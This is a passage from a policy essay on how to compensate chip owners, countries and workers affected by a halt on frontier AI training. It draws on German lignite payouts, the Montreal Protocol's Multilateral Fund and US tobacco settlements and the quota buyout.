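payment per megawatt = (electricity price − fuel − other running costs − carbon cost) × hours run per year × years.

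For an older plant, the government assumed that a megawatt-hour would sell for €44.09 and cost €26.75 to produce, including €19.46 for carbon permits. At 6,316 hours a year for four years, the difference comes to about €438,000 per megawatt. For newer plants, the government used five years. Applied to all of RWE's capacity, the formula would give far more than €2.6 billion. The €2.6 billion total is lower apparently because the government counted only closures before 2030.

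Jones and Brown objected to three of the assumptions. The government had used average prices from 2017 to 2019 for electricity and carbon delivered in 2021 to 2023, though the outlook for lignite had worsened by the time it signed the contract. It had assumed that closing a plant would save no fixed costs, such as wages and maintenance. And it had given no reason for choosing four or five years.

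| Change to the government's assumptions | Total for RWE and LEAG |
|---|---|
| None | €4.4 billion |
| Three years of lost profit | €2.8 billion |
| Prices from 2020 | €2.6 billion |
| Some fixed costs saved | €2.1 billion |
| All three changes | €0.34 billion |
| Only prices changed, to those of 5 May 2021 | €0.14 billion |

Greenpeace had an interest in a low figure, but the objection about fixed costs is hard to dispute, because an owner who closes a plant stops paying most of its staff.

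Critics also argued that many of the plants would have closed anyway. Thirteen of RWE's 16 units dated from the 1960s and 1970s, whereas coal plants worldwide had closed at an average age of 46. Carbon permits were becoming more expensive. The previous owner of LEAG's eastern plants had planned to close them earlier than the dates in the agreement. Two local energy companies claimed that the promise of compensation was keeping plants open. RWE answered that lignite plants are cheap to run once the plant and mine are built, so they would be among the last to leave the market.

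The European Commission, which polices government payments to companies in the EU, opened an investigation in March 2021. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) records the Commission's doubts about the German estimates, some of which counted lost profits as far ahead as 2061 and assumed that plants could run for up to 70 years.

Germany replaced them with a much narrower calculation for RWE, which covered only units closing by March 2025 and counted less than three years of lost profit for each. It took electricity and carbon prices from futures, contracts that fix a price now for delivery later. RWE could have used the same contracts to lock in its profit, so the estimate no longer depended on anyone's forecast. By this calculation, RWE lost €2.2 billion on eight units, while the payment was worth €1.7 billion after the Commission discounted the later installments. The Commission refused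 to count profits from 2026, but the remaining loss of €2.0 billion was still more than the payment. The Commission approved the payment in December 2023.

RWE's approval depended heavily on timing. Average German electricity prices rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022. At May 2021 prices, only €0.14 billion was justified for both companies together. Eighteen months later, the loss on eight of RWE's units alone was more than 15 times that amount. The Commission's test showed that the payment was not excessive at 2022 prices, but the original estimate had been right only by luck.

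RWE also agreed in 2022 to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. The government said this was because two older units would earn more by staying open for another 15 months. Another likely reason is that RWE no longer expected to earn much from lignite in the 2030s. If so, the original deal had included years of operation worth little to the company.

The Commission was stricter with LEAG, whose plants close later. Its November 2025 approval splits the €1.75 billion into two stages, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. The first covers the extra costs of early closure, such as supporting workers and restoring mines. The second covers lost profits, which officials will calculate with an agreed formula when each plant closes. Nordot's *EU green-lights German government compensation for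 coal phase-out* puts the first stage at about €1.2 billion and the second at up to €550 million. This arrangement is close to what the research institute Öko-Institut recommended in 2020, which was to set payments by a rule instead of a flat sum.

RWE's €2.6 billion is about €295,000 per megawatt, and LEAG's maximum is about €263,000. Hard coal owners received roughly a quarter as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the lignite payments also cover mines and arrive over many years. After discounting, RWE's payment is about €193,000 per megawatt, still around three times the auction price. Lignite plants also earned more than hard coal plants, so even an auction for them with enough bidders might have cost more than €75,000 per megawatt. But the lignite companies faced no competitor who might accept less.

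### Alberta's annual payments and the Dutch ban

Alberta based its payments on what owners had already invested. In 2016 the Canadian province agreed to pay three companies about C$97 million a year through 2030, or C$1.36 billion in total, if they stopped burning coal by the end of 2030. Federal rules would have closed 12 of the province's 18 coal units by then, so Alberta paid only for the other six. It multiplied each unit's book value by the share of its remaining life that fell after 2030. For example, the owner of a hypothetical unit with a book value of C$600 million and 30 years left, 16 of them after 2030, would get C$320 million.

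This method required no forecast of electricity prices, but it was expensive. The province paid roughly C$540,000 per megawatt for the six units, which had about 2,500 megawatts of capacity. The owners could also convert their plants to gas, and did so quickly. Alberta stopped using coal for power in June 2024, more than six years before the deadline, which suggests that the owners lost less by giving up coal than the formula assumed.

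Alberta compensated only the power companies, so Westmoreland, an American company whose mines supplied coal to some of the plants, took Canada to arbitration. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2022 because the company that brought it had not owned the mines when Alberta made its decision.

The Netherlands mostly gave owners time instead of money. A law passed in 2019 banned coal power from 2030 and let owners switch to other fuels. Only the Hemweg plant in Amsterdam had to close almost at once. Its owner, Vattenfall, received €52.5 million, or about €80,000 per megawatt, which is close to the price in the German auctions.

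RWE and Uniper, which had opened large Dutch coal plants in 2015 and 2016, both sought compensation but won none. RWE asked for €1.4 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Vattenfall had used against Germany. The German government made Uniper drop its treaty claim as a condition of rescuing the company in 2022. That November, a court in The Hague rejected both companies' claims under Dutch law, reasoning that they could have foreseen restrictions on coal when they invested and had enough time to adapt. RWE gave up its treaty case after a German court ruled in 2023 that the EU's bar on such claims by investors from one member state against another applied to RWE's case.

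A long notice period works for a power plant because the owner can earn back much of the investment before the ban begins. It would work badly for a training halt because delay would defeat the halt's purpose, and a ten-year notice period would outlast any chip now in use.

### Workers and coal regions

American coal companies lost most of their business without any national plan to compensate them or their workers. Customers switched to cheap gas, and coal mining jobs fell from about 90,000 in 2012 to fewer than half that a decade later. Several companies used bankruptcy to shed pension and health-care obligations. When the mining company Blackjewel collapsed in 2019, its workers' paychecks bounced, and some miners in Harlan County, Kentucky, blocked a coal train for weeks to demand their wages. Congress rescued the main miners' pension fund later that year, after the fund's members had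 spent years asking for help.

In *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (2005), Black, McKinnish and Sanders studied the coal decline of the 1980s in four states. They found that for every ten mining jobs lost, about three and a half more disappeared from local shops, services and construction.

Germany offers coal workers aged 58 or over who lose their jobs a monthly payment for up to five years, until their pensions begin. But companies were already offering early retirement, so the state took over a cost they would otherwise have paid. MCC's *Coal power companies to profit from early-retirement programme* (2019), a summary of research by a Berlin climate institute and the labor office's think tank, estimated that the payments would save companies €1.7 billion without speeding up job losses.

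The payments also missed many of the workers with the most to lose. German lignite workers would lose an estimated €2.2 billion of lifetime income if mining ended in 2030, or €1.5 billion if it ended in 2038. Most of this loss comes from taking worse-paid and less secure jobs, not from unemployment. Middle-aged workers lose most because they have reached a high wage and would have kept it for many years. The government's budget for older lignite miners, about €1.6 billion, would have covered much of the loss if it had gone to the workers who bear it.

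One alternative is wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. The United States has offered it to some workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the next four years than similar workers just under the minimum age.

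The evidence on retraining is mixed, and the best of it also comes from workers displaced by trade. D'Amico and Schochet's 2012 evaluation of the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance program found that participants earned less over four years than similar workers who hadn't taken part, partly because they spent time in training. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. It relied on differences in how readily officials approved applications, which makes the comparison closer to an experiment. Retraining therefore seems worth offering, but it's no substitute for replacing lost income.

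Germany's coal regions are due to receive far more than its coal workers are. The government committed about €40 billion through 2038 for railways, broadband, research institutes and other projects. The lignite industry directly employed about 20,000 people when the commission met, so the aid comes to some €2 million per job, which is too much to sensibly call compensation for lost wages.

It is too early to know what the €40 billion will achieve, because most of the closures and much of the spending are still to come, but older European programs give some indication. In *Going NUTS* (2010), Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich compared regions just poor enough to qualify for the EU's most generous aid with regions that narrowly missed it. Output per person grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster in the regions that qualified, but employment grew no faster. Such spending might therefore raise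 output in a town that lost a data center without bringing back its jobs.

### From power plants to chips

A closed coal plant has few uses other than burning a different fuel, while a chip barred from training can serve customers the same day. The plant might also have run for decades, whereas the chip will be obsolete in a few years regardless of policy. Because of these differences, a government could overpay in two ways. It could pay an owner to close a training cluster while the owner goes on renting out the same chips for inference. Or, if the halt is short, it could pay the price of permanent closure to an owner who returns to training when the halt ends.

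Annual payments would avoid the second problem. The government would pay for each year of restriction and stop when the halt ended or the chips would have worn out. Germany plans something similar for a few lignite units that will spend years on standby before closing, with payments based on the profits lost in those years.

The RWE case shows the risk of fixing the baseline far ahead. A government could instead base the rent that chips would have earned without a halt on contracts owners signed before it first proposed the halt, and only for as long as those contracts run. At the end of each year, it would subtract the rent the chips could earn from inference. It should estimate that rent from an index of actual deals, not the owner's books, because an owner who knows the state will cover any shortfall has no reason to look for good tenants. It should also deduct the costs an owner saves,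 which the German formula for lignite left out.

A slowly falling **price ceiling** would encourage chip owners to wait, because chips lose value quickly. Suppose the government offers up to $20,000 for each chip it wants to retire, and chips lose 23% of their value a year, the rate at which rents fall in the earlier valuation example. A chip worth $20,000 today will be worth $15,400 in a year. If the ceiling hasn't moved, its owner can rent it out for a year and then sell it to the government for $4,600 more than it is worth. To remove the incentive to wait, the ceiling would have to fall by at least 6% a quarter. Germany's ceiling fell by 46% in a little under three years, while a chip would lose about half its value over that time.

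Even with a well-designed price ceiling, owners might keep their chips rather than bid if a strict halt raised the rent on existing chips, as German coal plant owners kept their plants during the energy crisis. An auction therefore needs a credible threat against owners who won't sell. The United States could threaten to ban large training runs without compensation, but probably not to seize chips without paying for them.

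Whether an auction would work also depends on the number of owners. It could work for smaller cloud companies, universities and start-ups, because there are many of them. The hyperscalers, like the lignite companies, are few. If a government wanted most of their training chips, each company would know that the government couldn't reach its target without it. The government would do better to pay them by a published formula and have an outside body check the result, as the European Commission did in Germany.

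If the government ranked bids by cost per unit of training capacity, it would tend to buy the newest chips first, just as Germany closed some of its newest coal plants. That might be right for chips, since the newest are the most useful for training a frontier model. But the owners of older chips would face less competition and could charge higher rents, so the government should take that gain into account if it later compensates them for the halt.

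**Proof of closure** is much harder to get for chips than for coal plants. A coal plant that keeps running after its promised closure needs trainloads of coal and sends power into a monitored grid, while a data center that switches back to training may look much the same from outside. If the state wants the chips gone, it should pay only after inspectors have recorded their serial numbers and watched the chips being destroyed. If it only wants training to stop, it should pay in installments after each inspection and recover the money from owners who cheat. Germany's original contract with RWE, by contrast, provided for 15 equal yearly payments starting with the first closure, so Germany would have paid for many plants long before they shut, as Clean Energy Wire's *German lignite exit contract lacks transparency on compensation* reports.

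Finally, an owner who sells old chips to the government could spend the money on new ones. Since newer chips do more work per dollar, the owner might end up with more computing power than before. Germany's coal commission agreed that nobody would open new coal plants. Without a similar limit on new training clusters, a chip buyout could help pay for the machines the halt was meant to restrict.

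## Paying other countries: lessons from the Montreal Protocol

If only one country banned training, labs could move their training abroad, so a government that ordered a halt would want other countries to join. Some would lose a great deal by agreeing. Few of these countries could sue for their losses, but they could refuse to sign.

### The countries that would claim

Chip suppliers and Gulf states have large sums at stake. The Gulf project costs in the table are based on Huang's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

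| Country | Exposure | What would soften the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | About $640 billion of exports in 2025, mostly electronics. The chip maker TSMC had revenue of $122 billion, just under a fifth of it from AI chips | TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars |
| South Korea | $173 billion of chip exports in 2025, about a quarter of all its exports | Phone and computer makers would buy some of the memory chips |
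| Netherlands | ASML's sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 | Its machines print every kind of advanced chip |
| United Arab Emirates | A planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, or $250 billion to $300 billion | Much of it is unbuilt, and it could run existing models |
| Saudi Arabia | Plans for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, or $95 billion to $114 billion | The same |

The actual losses would be much smaller than these sums, since a supplier that loses sales also spends less on materials and electricity. AI demand has made memory chips scarce and expensive, so part of South Korea's loss would become savings for phone buyers everywhere.

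China trains its own advanced models, which are some months behind the best American ones. A halt could keep China behind, which it would probably mind more than any lost revenue, and payments wouldn't do much to address that concern.

Most poorer countries have no large training clusters to shut down, but they would lose whatever better models might have done for their clinics, schools and farms.

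### From a factory to a payment

The best precedent for paying so many countries is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. India and China did not join until the treaty's members created a Multilateral Fund in 1990 to help developing countries comply.

Richer members pay into the Fund in proportion to their United Nations dues, with no country paying more than 22% of the total. Developing countries qualified for funding if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and similar chemicals per person per year, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's technical panel.

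The Fund covers incremental cost, the extra cost a party bears by complying, net of any savings. Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* sets out what counts:

- converting a factory, including patents and retraining
- retiring equipment early or leaving it idle, subject to cutoff dates
- higher running costs, but only for a transition period.

Officials must also deduct savings, check for double counting and consider what else the owner could do with the plant. This resembles the stranded-value rule for chips, which subtracts what the chips can still earn.

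The Fund caps each grant at a set amount per kilogram of chemical eliminated. Suppose a factory uses 50,000 kilograms a year of HCFC-141b, a chemical that makes insulating foam expand. The cap for this kind of foam has long been $7.83 per kilogram.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $350,000 |
| Trials and retraining | $50,000 |
| Dearer materials during the transition | $60,000 |
| Resale of old equipment | −$20,000 |
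| **Incremental cost** | **$440,000** |
| **Limit (50,000 × $7.83)** | **$391,500** |

The factory gets $391,500 and pays the other $48,500 itself. If foreigners owned a fifth of it, the Fund would cut the grant by a fifth, to about $313,000, because it doesn't pay for foreign-owned shares. TEAP takes 15% off its estimates for manufacturing to allow for foreign ownership. Small firms get a higher limit.

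The country's government applies through one of four international agencies, such as the World Bank. An executive committee of seven donor countries and seven developing countries then decides. If the committee can't reach consensus, approval requires a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so neither group can set the price alone.

The money arrives in installments. Under a country agreement published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, each installment is paid only if the country has met its targets for every year so far, and an independent check must normally confirm this. A factory that has done what was required may therefore have to wait for its money because others in the same country haven't.

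Switching chemicals takes a lot of practical work. Bestopuf, an Indian maker of insulating foam, tried several replacements for HCFC-141b and had trouble with foam that shrank or came out at the wrong density. A state technical institute tested its samples and trained its staff, and Bestopuf settled on methyl formate. Multilateral Fund's *A firsthand account* (2025) adds that 160 of the 204 eligible foam companies in India took support, and the other 44 switched at their own expense. The program's budget of nearly $20 million works out at about $6 for each kilogram of HCFC-141b the 204 companies had used.

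### Buying out the producers

Converting foam makers would have achieved little if chemical plants had kept producing CFCs. In 1999, the Fund approved $150 million to close all of China's CFC plants over ten years, edie reported. That June, India's producers settled for $82 million (Business Standard, 1999). By December, the Fund had cleared $80 million for four companies, according to *Montreal Protocol clears $80 million payout to four cos* (Economic Times, 1999).

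China was making roughly 45,000 tons of CFCs a year and India about half that, so both deals cost between $3 and $4 per kilogram of yearly output. The Chinese price may have served as a benchmark for the Indian one.

China's first projects paid companies one at a time. World Bank (2014) describes this approach, which gave the government no control over national output, as slow and costly. A later program set a plan for each industry and awarded contracts through annual bidding to the companies that asked for the least per kilogram. Payment depended on performance, and inspectors confirmed that old equipment had been dismantled. China closed its last six CFC plants in July 2007, two and a half years early. Grants for the whole program, which also covered several other chemicals, totaled $440 million.

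The Fund later offered China up to $385 million to stop making HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* notes that the offer also covered unused production capacity. Paying for idle plants was useful because their owners could otherwise have restarted them once other closures had raised the price of HCFCs. Owners could likewise restart training chips that they had only switched off.

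By the end of 2025, the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries. At this year's rate, the world spends that much on AI infrastructure in less than two days.

In November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The new contributions are the smallest since the Fund's start-up years. Just before the deal, the technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates considered the budget too small.

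At talks in July, two donors, Australia and the United States, reasonably answered that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the large sum left over supports them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) also records a dispute over the baseline. The panel had measured cuts from the treaty's reference level, while several donors wanted it to start from what countries actually use. Where actual use is already below the reference level, the panel's method can budget for cuts that have already happened.

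### What made countries join and stay

Money was only one reason the treaty worked, and probably not the main one for the countries that paid. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) cites a US government estimate from the 1980s that the treaty would bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had taken part, cutting CFCs would have been worth nearly $1.4 trillion to them.

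The cost was low because substitutes were already being developed, some of them by DuPont, the largest CFC producer. A ban would remove cheap CFCs from the market and let DuPont sell patented replacements at a higher price, so the company could expect to profit from a treaty it might otherwise have fought.

The treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries risked losing suppliers and some export customers. Taiwan couldn't join because it isn't a UN member, but it followed the rules to protect its trade. Members can also suspend another member's trading rights. They first did this in November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs.

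Developing countries also got extra time. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries only had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. The extra time often let companies replace machines when they wore out instead of scrapping them early, which reduced the Fund's costs.

### Payments that backfired

The worst payment scheme in this area was part of another treaty, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. Kyoto let them earn as many carbon credits for destroying one ton of HFC-23 as for avoiding 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide.

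Wara (2007), in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, calculated that buyers would pay up to €4.7 billion in credits for burning HFC-23, which could be done for less than €100 million. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. The rules were meant to limit credits to established plants and past levels of waste, but Schneider (2011), in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM*, found plants that produced more HFC-23 when they could claim credits for it than when they couldn't.

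The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013, and China then supported its producers directly. According to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018), emissions fell from 62.5% in 2013 to 2.2% in 2016. However, global atmospheric measurements still show more HFC-23 than countries report, and members were still discussing the gap last month. The Multilateral Fund now also pays for destroying HFC-23, but it covers the cost of the work rather than the market value of the avoided emissions, so factories have much less reason to produce extra waste.

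The Protocol also failed to prevent some illegal production. Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that emissions of CFC-11, which the world had supposedly stopped making in 2010, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Fund had paid to close the known plants, but that didn't prevent new ones from being built in secret. Emissions fell after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown.

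The Fund also paid for conversions that didn't last. Many factories moved from CFCs to HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less, and some then moved to HFCs, which don't damage it but warm the climate. The treaty now restricts all three. An AI fund could make a similar mistake if it paid owners to convert training clusters to inference and a later agreement restricted inference too.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

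Refrigerators can keep food cold without CFCs, but people waiting for a better model to find new drugs would have only partial substitutes. Labs could keep selling access to their current models, but unlike DuPont, which had replacements for CFCs to sell, they would have no comparable new product.

Rivalry is a bigger problem. The United States would have gained from giving up CFCs even if no other country had, but a country that stops training frontier AI while others continue may fall behind. Foam makers that cheated on CFCs saved some money, while a country that cheated on an AI halt could gain a military advantage. It's hard to imagine a payment that would persuade the United States or China to accept the risk of the other cheating. Each would want proof that the other had stopped, and any compensation for its companies would presumably come from its own government.

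Scientists reported the rise in CFC-11 emissions six years after it began, even though anyone can measure the gas in the air. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a secret lab would need about 1/700 as much after six years. A fund could not safely rely on catching cheats afterwards, so inspections would have to work from the first day.

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits might transfer better to AI, because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that print them. Members could refuse to supply countries that stayed out. This threat would be weaker against China, which makes its own AI chips, than against the Gulf states. It would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which would lose sales by enforcing it.

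These suppliers don't fit the Fund's rules. They are rich, and if every country contributed in proportion to its UN dues, Brazil would help compensate the Netherlands. Taiwan isn't in the UN and would need a separate arrangement. The Fund's list of costs covers idle factories, which might help a chip maker under a strict halt, but it has no category for a company like ASML that sells equipment to chip makers.

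The main reason to pay suppliers is therefore to buy their cooperation, and a negotiated contract would suit that better than a grant formula. For example, members might guarantee to buy a minimum number of chips for permitted uses. Suppliers would receive less for chips they could sell elsewhere, and more if a halt left their factories idle.

### What an AI fund could keep

Much of the Fund's machinery would still be useful for countries that host training clusters but have no frontier lab of their own. Suppose such a country has 20,000 training chips, customers rent them 70% of the time, and the halt lowers the rent by $1 an hour. The yearly loss is

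20,000 × 6,132 hours × $1 = about $123 million.

The fund would subtract any savings, cap the payment per chip, and release the money only after an inspection. If an American cloud company owned the cluster, the Fund's rule on foreign ownership would reduce the grant to zero. That seems right, since the company's shareholders would bear the loss, not the host country.

The agreement should also set a limit for the whole country, as China's industry plans did. Otherwise one data center could collect a payment for stopping while another took over its work. The Protocol's equal vote for payers and recipients would be worth keeping. So would setting a new budget every three years, because nobody can predict chip rents a decade ahead.

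Under incremental-cost accounting, the poorest countries would receive almost nothing. They have no clusters to convert, so their cost of complying is close to zero, however much they might have gained from better models. If the members of an agreement want to compensate these countries for the delay, they need a separate budget.

### Access as payment

That budget could pay for access to existing models, running on chips that the halt had freed from research. Renting 100,000 of these chips at $2 an hour each, for the same 70% of the time, would cost about $1.2 billion a year. This demand would also help keep up rental prices, so the chips' owners would lose less and should receive less compensation.

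Anyone can already download capable AI models for free, so giving a country access to a better one is worth only the improvement over the best free model, plus whatever the donor pays to run it. A clinic would gain little from either model if it lacks reliable electricity or if neither works in the local language. Some governments would reasonably prefer cash, which they could spend on nurses.

Computing capacity would appeal more to countries that want an AI industry of their own. Under a strict agreement, large clusters would have to sit in monitored facilities anyway, and members could place some of them in the Gulf or in poorer countries. The hosts would earn rent, and local companies could use the chips. But the chips could still be used for training, so a host that expelled its inspectors would keep the computing capacity the agreement was meant to control.

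How a donor provides a model matters for the same reason. A donor that hands over the weights can't take them back if the recipient breaks the agreement. If it instead provides access through a remote service, it can end that access the same day, which suits the Fund's practice of paying in installments. But if a country's hospitals came to depend on that service, its operator would have power over them, so the country might ask for a second supplier before signing.

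## Making the industry pay: lessons from tobacco

German taxpayers paid the owners of coal plants, and donor governments paid into the Multilateral Fund. American cigarette makers, by contrast, have financed compensation themselves, under arrangements that people often confuse with one another.

| | Master Settlement Agreement (1998) | Growers' fund (1999) | Quota buyout (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
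| Who received the money | 46 state governments | Tobacco farmers and quota owners in 14 states | Tobacco farmers and quota owners |
| Why the companies paid | To end the states' lawsuits | Dearer cigarettes would reduce demand for leaf | Congress required it |
| Amount | About $206 billion over the first 25 years | $5.15 billion promised over 12 years | About $9.6 billion over 10 years |

The buyout is a closer parallel to paying for a halt than the Master Settlement is, because it compensated people who lost from a change in policy, while the settlement compensated states for harm caused by tobacco.

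### What the cigarette makers agreed to pay

By 1998 more than 40 states had sued the tobacco industry, according to R.J. Reynolds Tobacco's *Master Settlement Agreement*. They wanted to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. The companies' own documents showed that executives had known for decades that smoking was dangerous. Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers settled with the other 46, which gave up their claims for health-care costs in return for yearly payments and limits on advertising.

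The payments have no end date. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains that they rise with inflation, by at least 3% a year, and fall when cigarette sales drop below their 1997 level. Leaving out some smaller adjustments,

yearly payment = base amount × inflation factor × (1 − 0.98 × fall in sales since 1997).

In 1999 Heidi Heitkamp, North Dakota's attorney general, told the North Dakota Legislature that Philip Morris expected the tobacco industry to lose 30% of its US market in ten years. With 3% annual inflation, a $100 payment would become $100 × 1.344 × 0.706, or about $95, after those ten years. The states had negotiated payments that would stay fairly steady in dollars if smoking declined slowly, though inflation would reduce what the money could buy.

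Smokers seem to have paid nearly all of the cost of the tobacco settlements. Within days of signing the national settlement, the biggest companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. That settlement and the four separate ones came to roughly $10 billion a year, or about 41 cents for each pack sold in 1997. The North Carolina Business Court's *State v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2005) also describes the increases as a way to cover the cost. The companies still lost some sales, but the national settlement worked much like a cigarette tax, and smokers are poorer than average.

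### Keeping smaller firms from undercutting the deal

A company that stayed out of the settlement could sell cheaper cigarettes, so the agreement offered smaller firms a discount for joining quickly. A firm that signed within 90 days paid only on sales above its 1998 market share or 125% of its 1997 share (*S&M Brands, Inc. v. Stein*, North Carolina Business Court, 2020). A firm with 1% of the market in both years could therefore sell up to 1.25% without paying anything. Firms that joined later paid on all their sales. One of them, General Tobacco, argued that the exemptions gave its competitors an unfair advantage, but it lost on appeal in 2012 (Insurance Journal, 2012).

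States also passed laws requiring firms outside the settlement to put money into escrow accounts, from which a state could collect if it later won a case against them. The states had a strong reason to enforce these laws. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute* explains that the settlement payments states receive can fall if outside firms take business from the firms that signed. Beyond the first two percentage points, each point of lost market share can cut the payments by 3%, unless a state shows that it enforced its escrow law diligently.

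This clause has caused legal disputes for two decades. An agreement with Massachusetts gave three small firms until 15 April 2026 to pay sums they had withheld for sales from 2005 to 2011. One of them, Vector Tobacco, owed $47,295.11.

### How the states spent the money and came to depend on it

The settlement did not require states to spend the money on smokers. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that from 2000 to 2005 states allocated about 30% of it to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and less than 4% to tobacco control. Kentucky, unusually, reserved half of its payments by law to help its farmers move into other crops and livestock.

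Some states wanted the money sooner and sold bonds that they would repay from future settlement payments. In 2002 Washington State sold 29.2% of its future payments, according to the prospectus of the bond issuer, the Tobacco Settlement Authority (2002). In principle such a sale reduces a state's financial stake in smoking. If a $100 million payment falls by 10%, the state loses $7.1 million instead of $10 million, and the bond issuer loses the rest. But a state that has already spent the proceeds has less income left to absorb a fall. California and New York also increased their stake by promising to help repay some of their bonds from their own budgets if tobacco payments fell short.

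The conflict of interest became clear in 2003. An Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict that it had misled smokers about light cigarettes. The company warned that it might then miss its next payment to the states. More than 30 attorneys general, whose states had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked for a smaller bond.

States kept raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking indoors, and US cigarette sales have fallen by more than 60% since 1997. Dependence on tobacco money didn't stop states from discouraging smoking, but it gave them a reason to protect the companies from financial ruin.

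### Buying out the right to grow tobacco

From 1938 the federal government limited how much tobacco each farm could sell. The limit, called a quota, belonged to the landowner, who could grow the crop or rent the quota to another farmer. A price support kept tobacco expensive. By 2004 many quota owners no longer farmed and collected rent instead.

The system broke down as demand fell. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* describes a downward spiral in which high prices drove buyers to foreign leaf, officials cut the quotas in response, and growers could sell less and less. Congress ended the program in October 2004. Starting with the next crop, anyone could grow any amount of tobacco anywhere in the country.

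Owners received $7 per pound of their basic quota for 2002, and growers $3 per pound of their effective quota, both paid in ten equal yearly installments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The effective quota was the basic quota adjusted mainly for tobacco the farm had sold above or below its limit the year before.

Suppose a retired farmer owned a basic quota of 10,000 pounds and rented it to a neighbor, whose effective quota was 11,000 pounds because some had gone unused:

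- The owner received 10,000 × $7 = $70,000, or $7,000 a year.
- The grower received 11,000 × $3 = $33,000, or $3,300 a year.

At a 5% discount rate, the owner's installments were worth about $57,000 when they began. Whether that was generous depends on what would otherwise have happened to the quota. Assuming it earned rent of 50 cents a pound, the lost rent was worth $105,000 if the quota would have stayed the same size forever, but only $35,000 if officials would have kept cutting it by 10% a year.

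Using 2002 as the reference year meant that nobody could increase a claim by planting more once a buyout looked likely. It also kept the quota cuts of 2003 and 2004 from reducing owners' claims.

Manufacturers and importers paid for the buyout through a federal charge of roughly 5 cents a pack. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* recounts that Philip Morris had nevertheless endorsed the idea. One likely reason is that ending the price support would make American leaf cheaper. The charge also applied to competitors that had stayed out of the Master Settlement.

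The number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007, according to the US agricultural census. It had already fallen by more than a third in the five years before 2002. At that rate, about 35,000 farms would have been left in 2007, so the end of quotas may account for the loss of some 19,000. The harvest fell from about 880 million pounds in 2004 to 650 million in 2005, but recovered to 800 million in 2008 because the remaining farmers planted more.

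The effect on a grower's income depended on whether the grower had owned or rented the quota. Leaf prices fell by about a fifth, or 40 cents a pound, in the first year. A grower who had been renting quota for 50 cents a pound no longer paid that rent and ended up slightly better off. One who had owned the quota lost the 40 cents but received $10 a pound in compensation over ten years. Farm laborers and the warehouses that auctioned the leaf received nothing, because Congress paid for quotas and not for jobs. An AI program that paid only for property would also leave out builders and technicians.

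### The fund that the buyout replaced

The companies had been paying growers since 1999 through the National Tobacco Grower Settlement Trust. They had promised the trust $5.15 billion by 2010, but the trust agreement let them subtract what they paid under any new federal program for growers. When Congress passed the buyout, the companies stopped paying into the trust and asked for a refund.

On December 23, a trial court reluctantly excused the companies from most of their 2004 payment, according to NC Business Litigation Report. The North Carolina Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005, and Kelley Drye's *KDW Wins Supreme Court Appeal for JPMC* (2005) puts the amount the companies had to pay at over $300 million. The companies still stopped making the later payments, which were about half of what they had originally promised.

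The buyout was worth more to most growers than the fund payments they lost. But farmers in Maryland and Pennsylvania had never been part of the quota program, so they lost the payments and got nothing from the buyout. RTTNews' *N.C. Supreme Court Rules In Favor Of 3 Tobacco Companies* reports that Maryland's growers had been due about $13 million through 2010 and Pennsylvania's $9 million. An AI fund should also avoid paying people twice, but it should subtract other aid only from the claims of people who receive it.

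### A levy on inference

A government could likewise charge AI companies for inference during a halt and use the money to pay workers and towns. The buyout is a better model than the Master Settlement because Congress capped its total cost, named the recipients in the law, and limited the charge to ten years. Revenue from an inference levy with no end date would probably end up in the general budget, as much of the states' tobacco money did.

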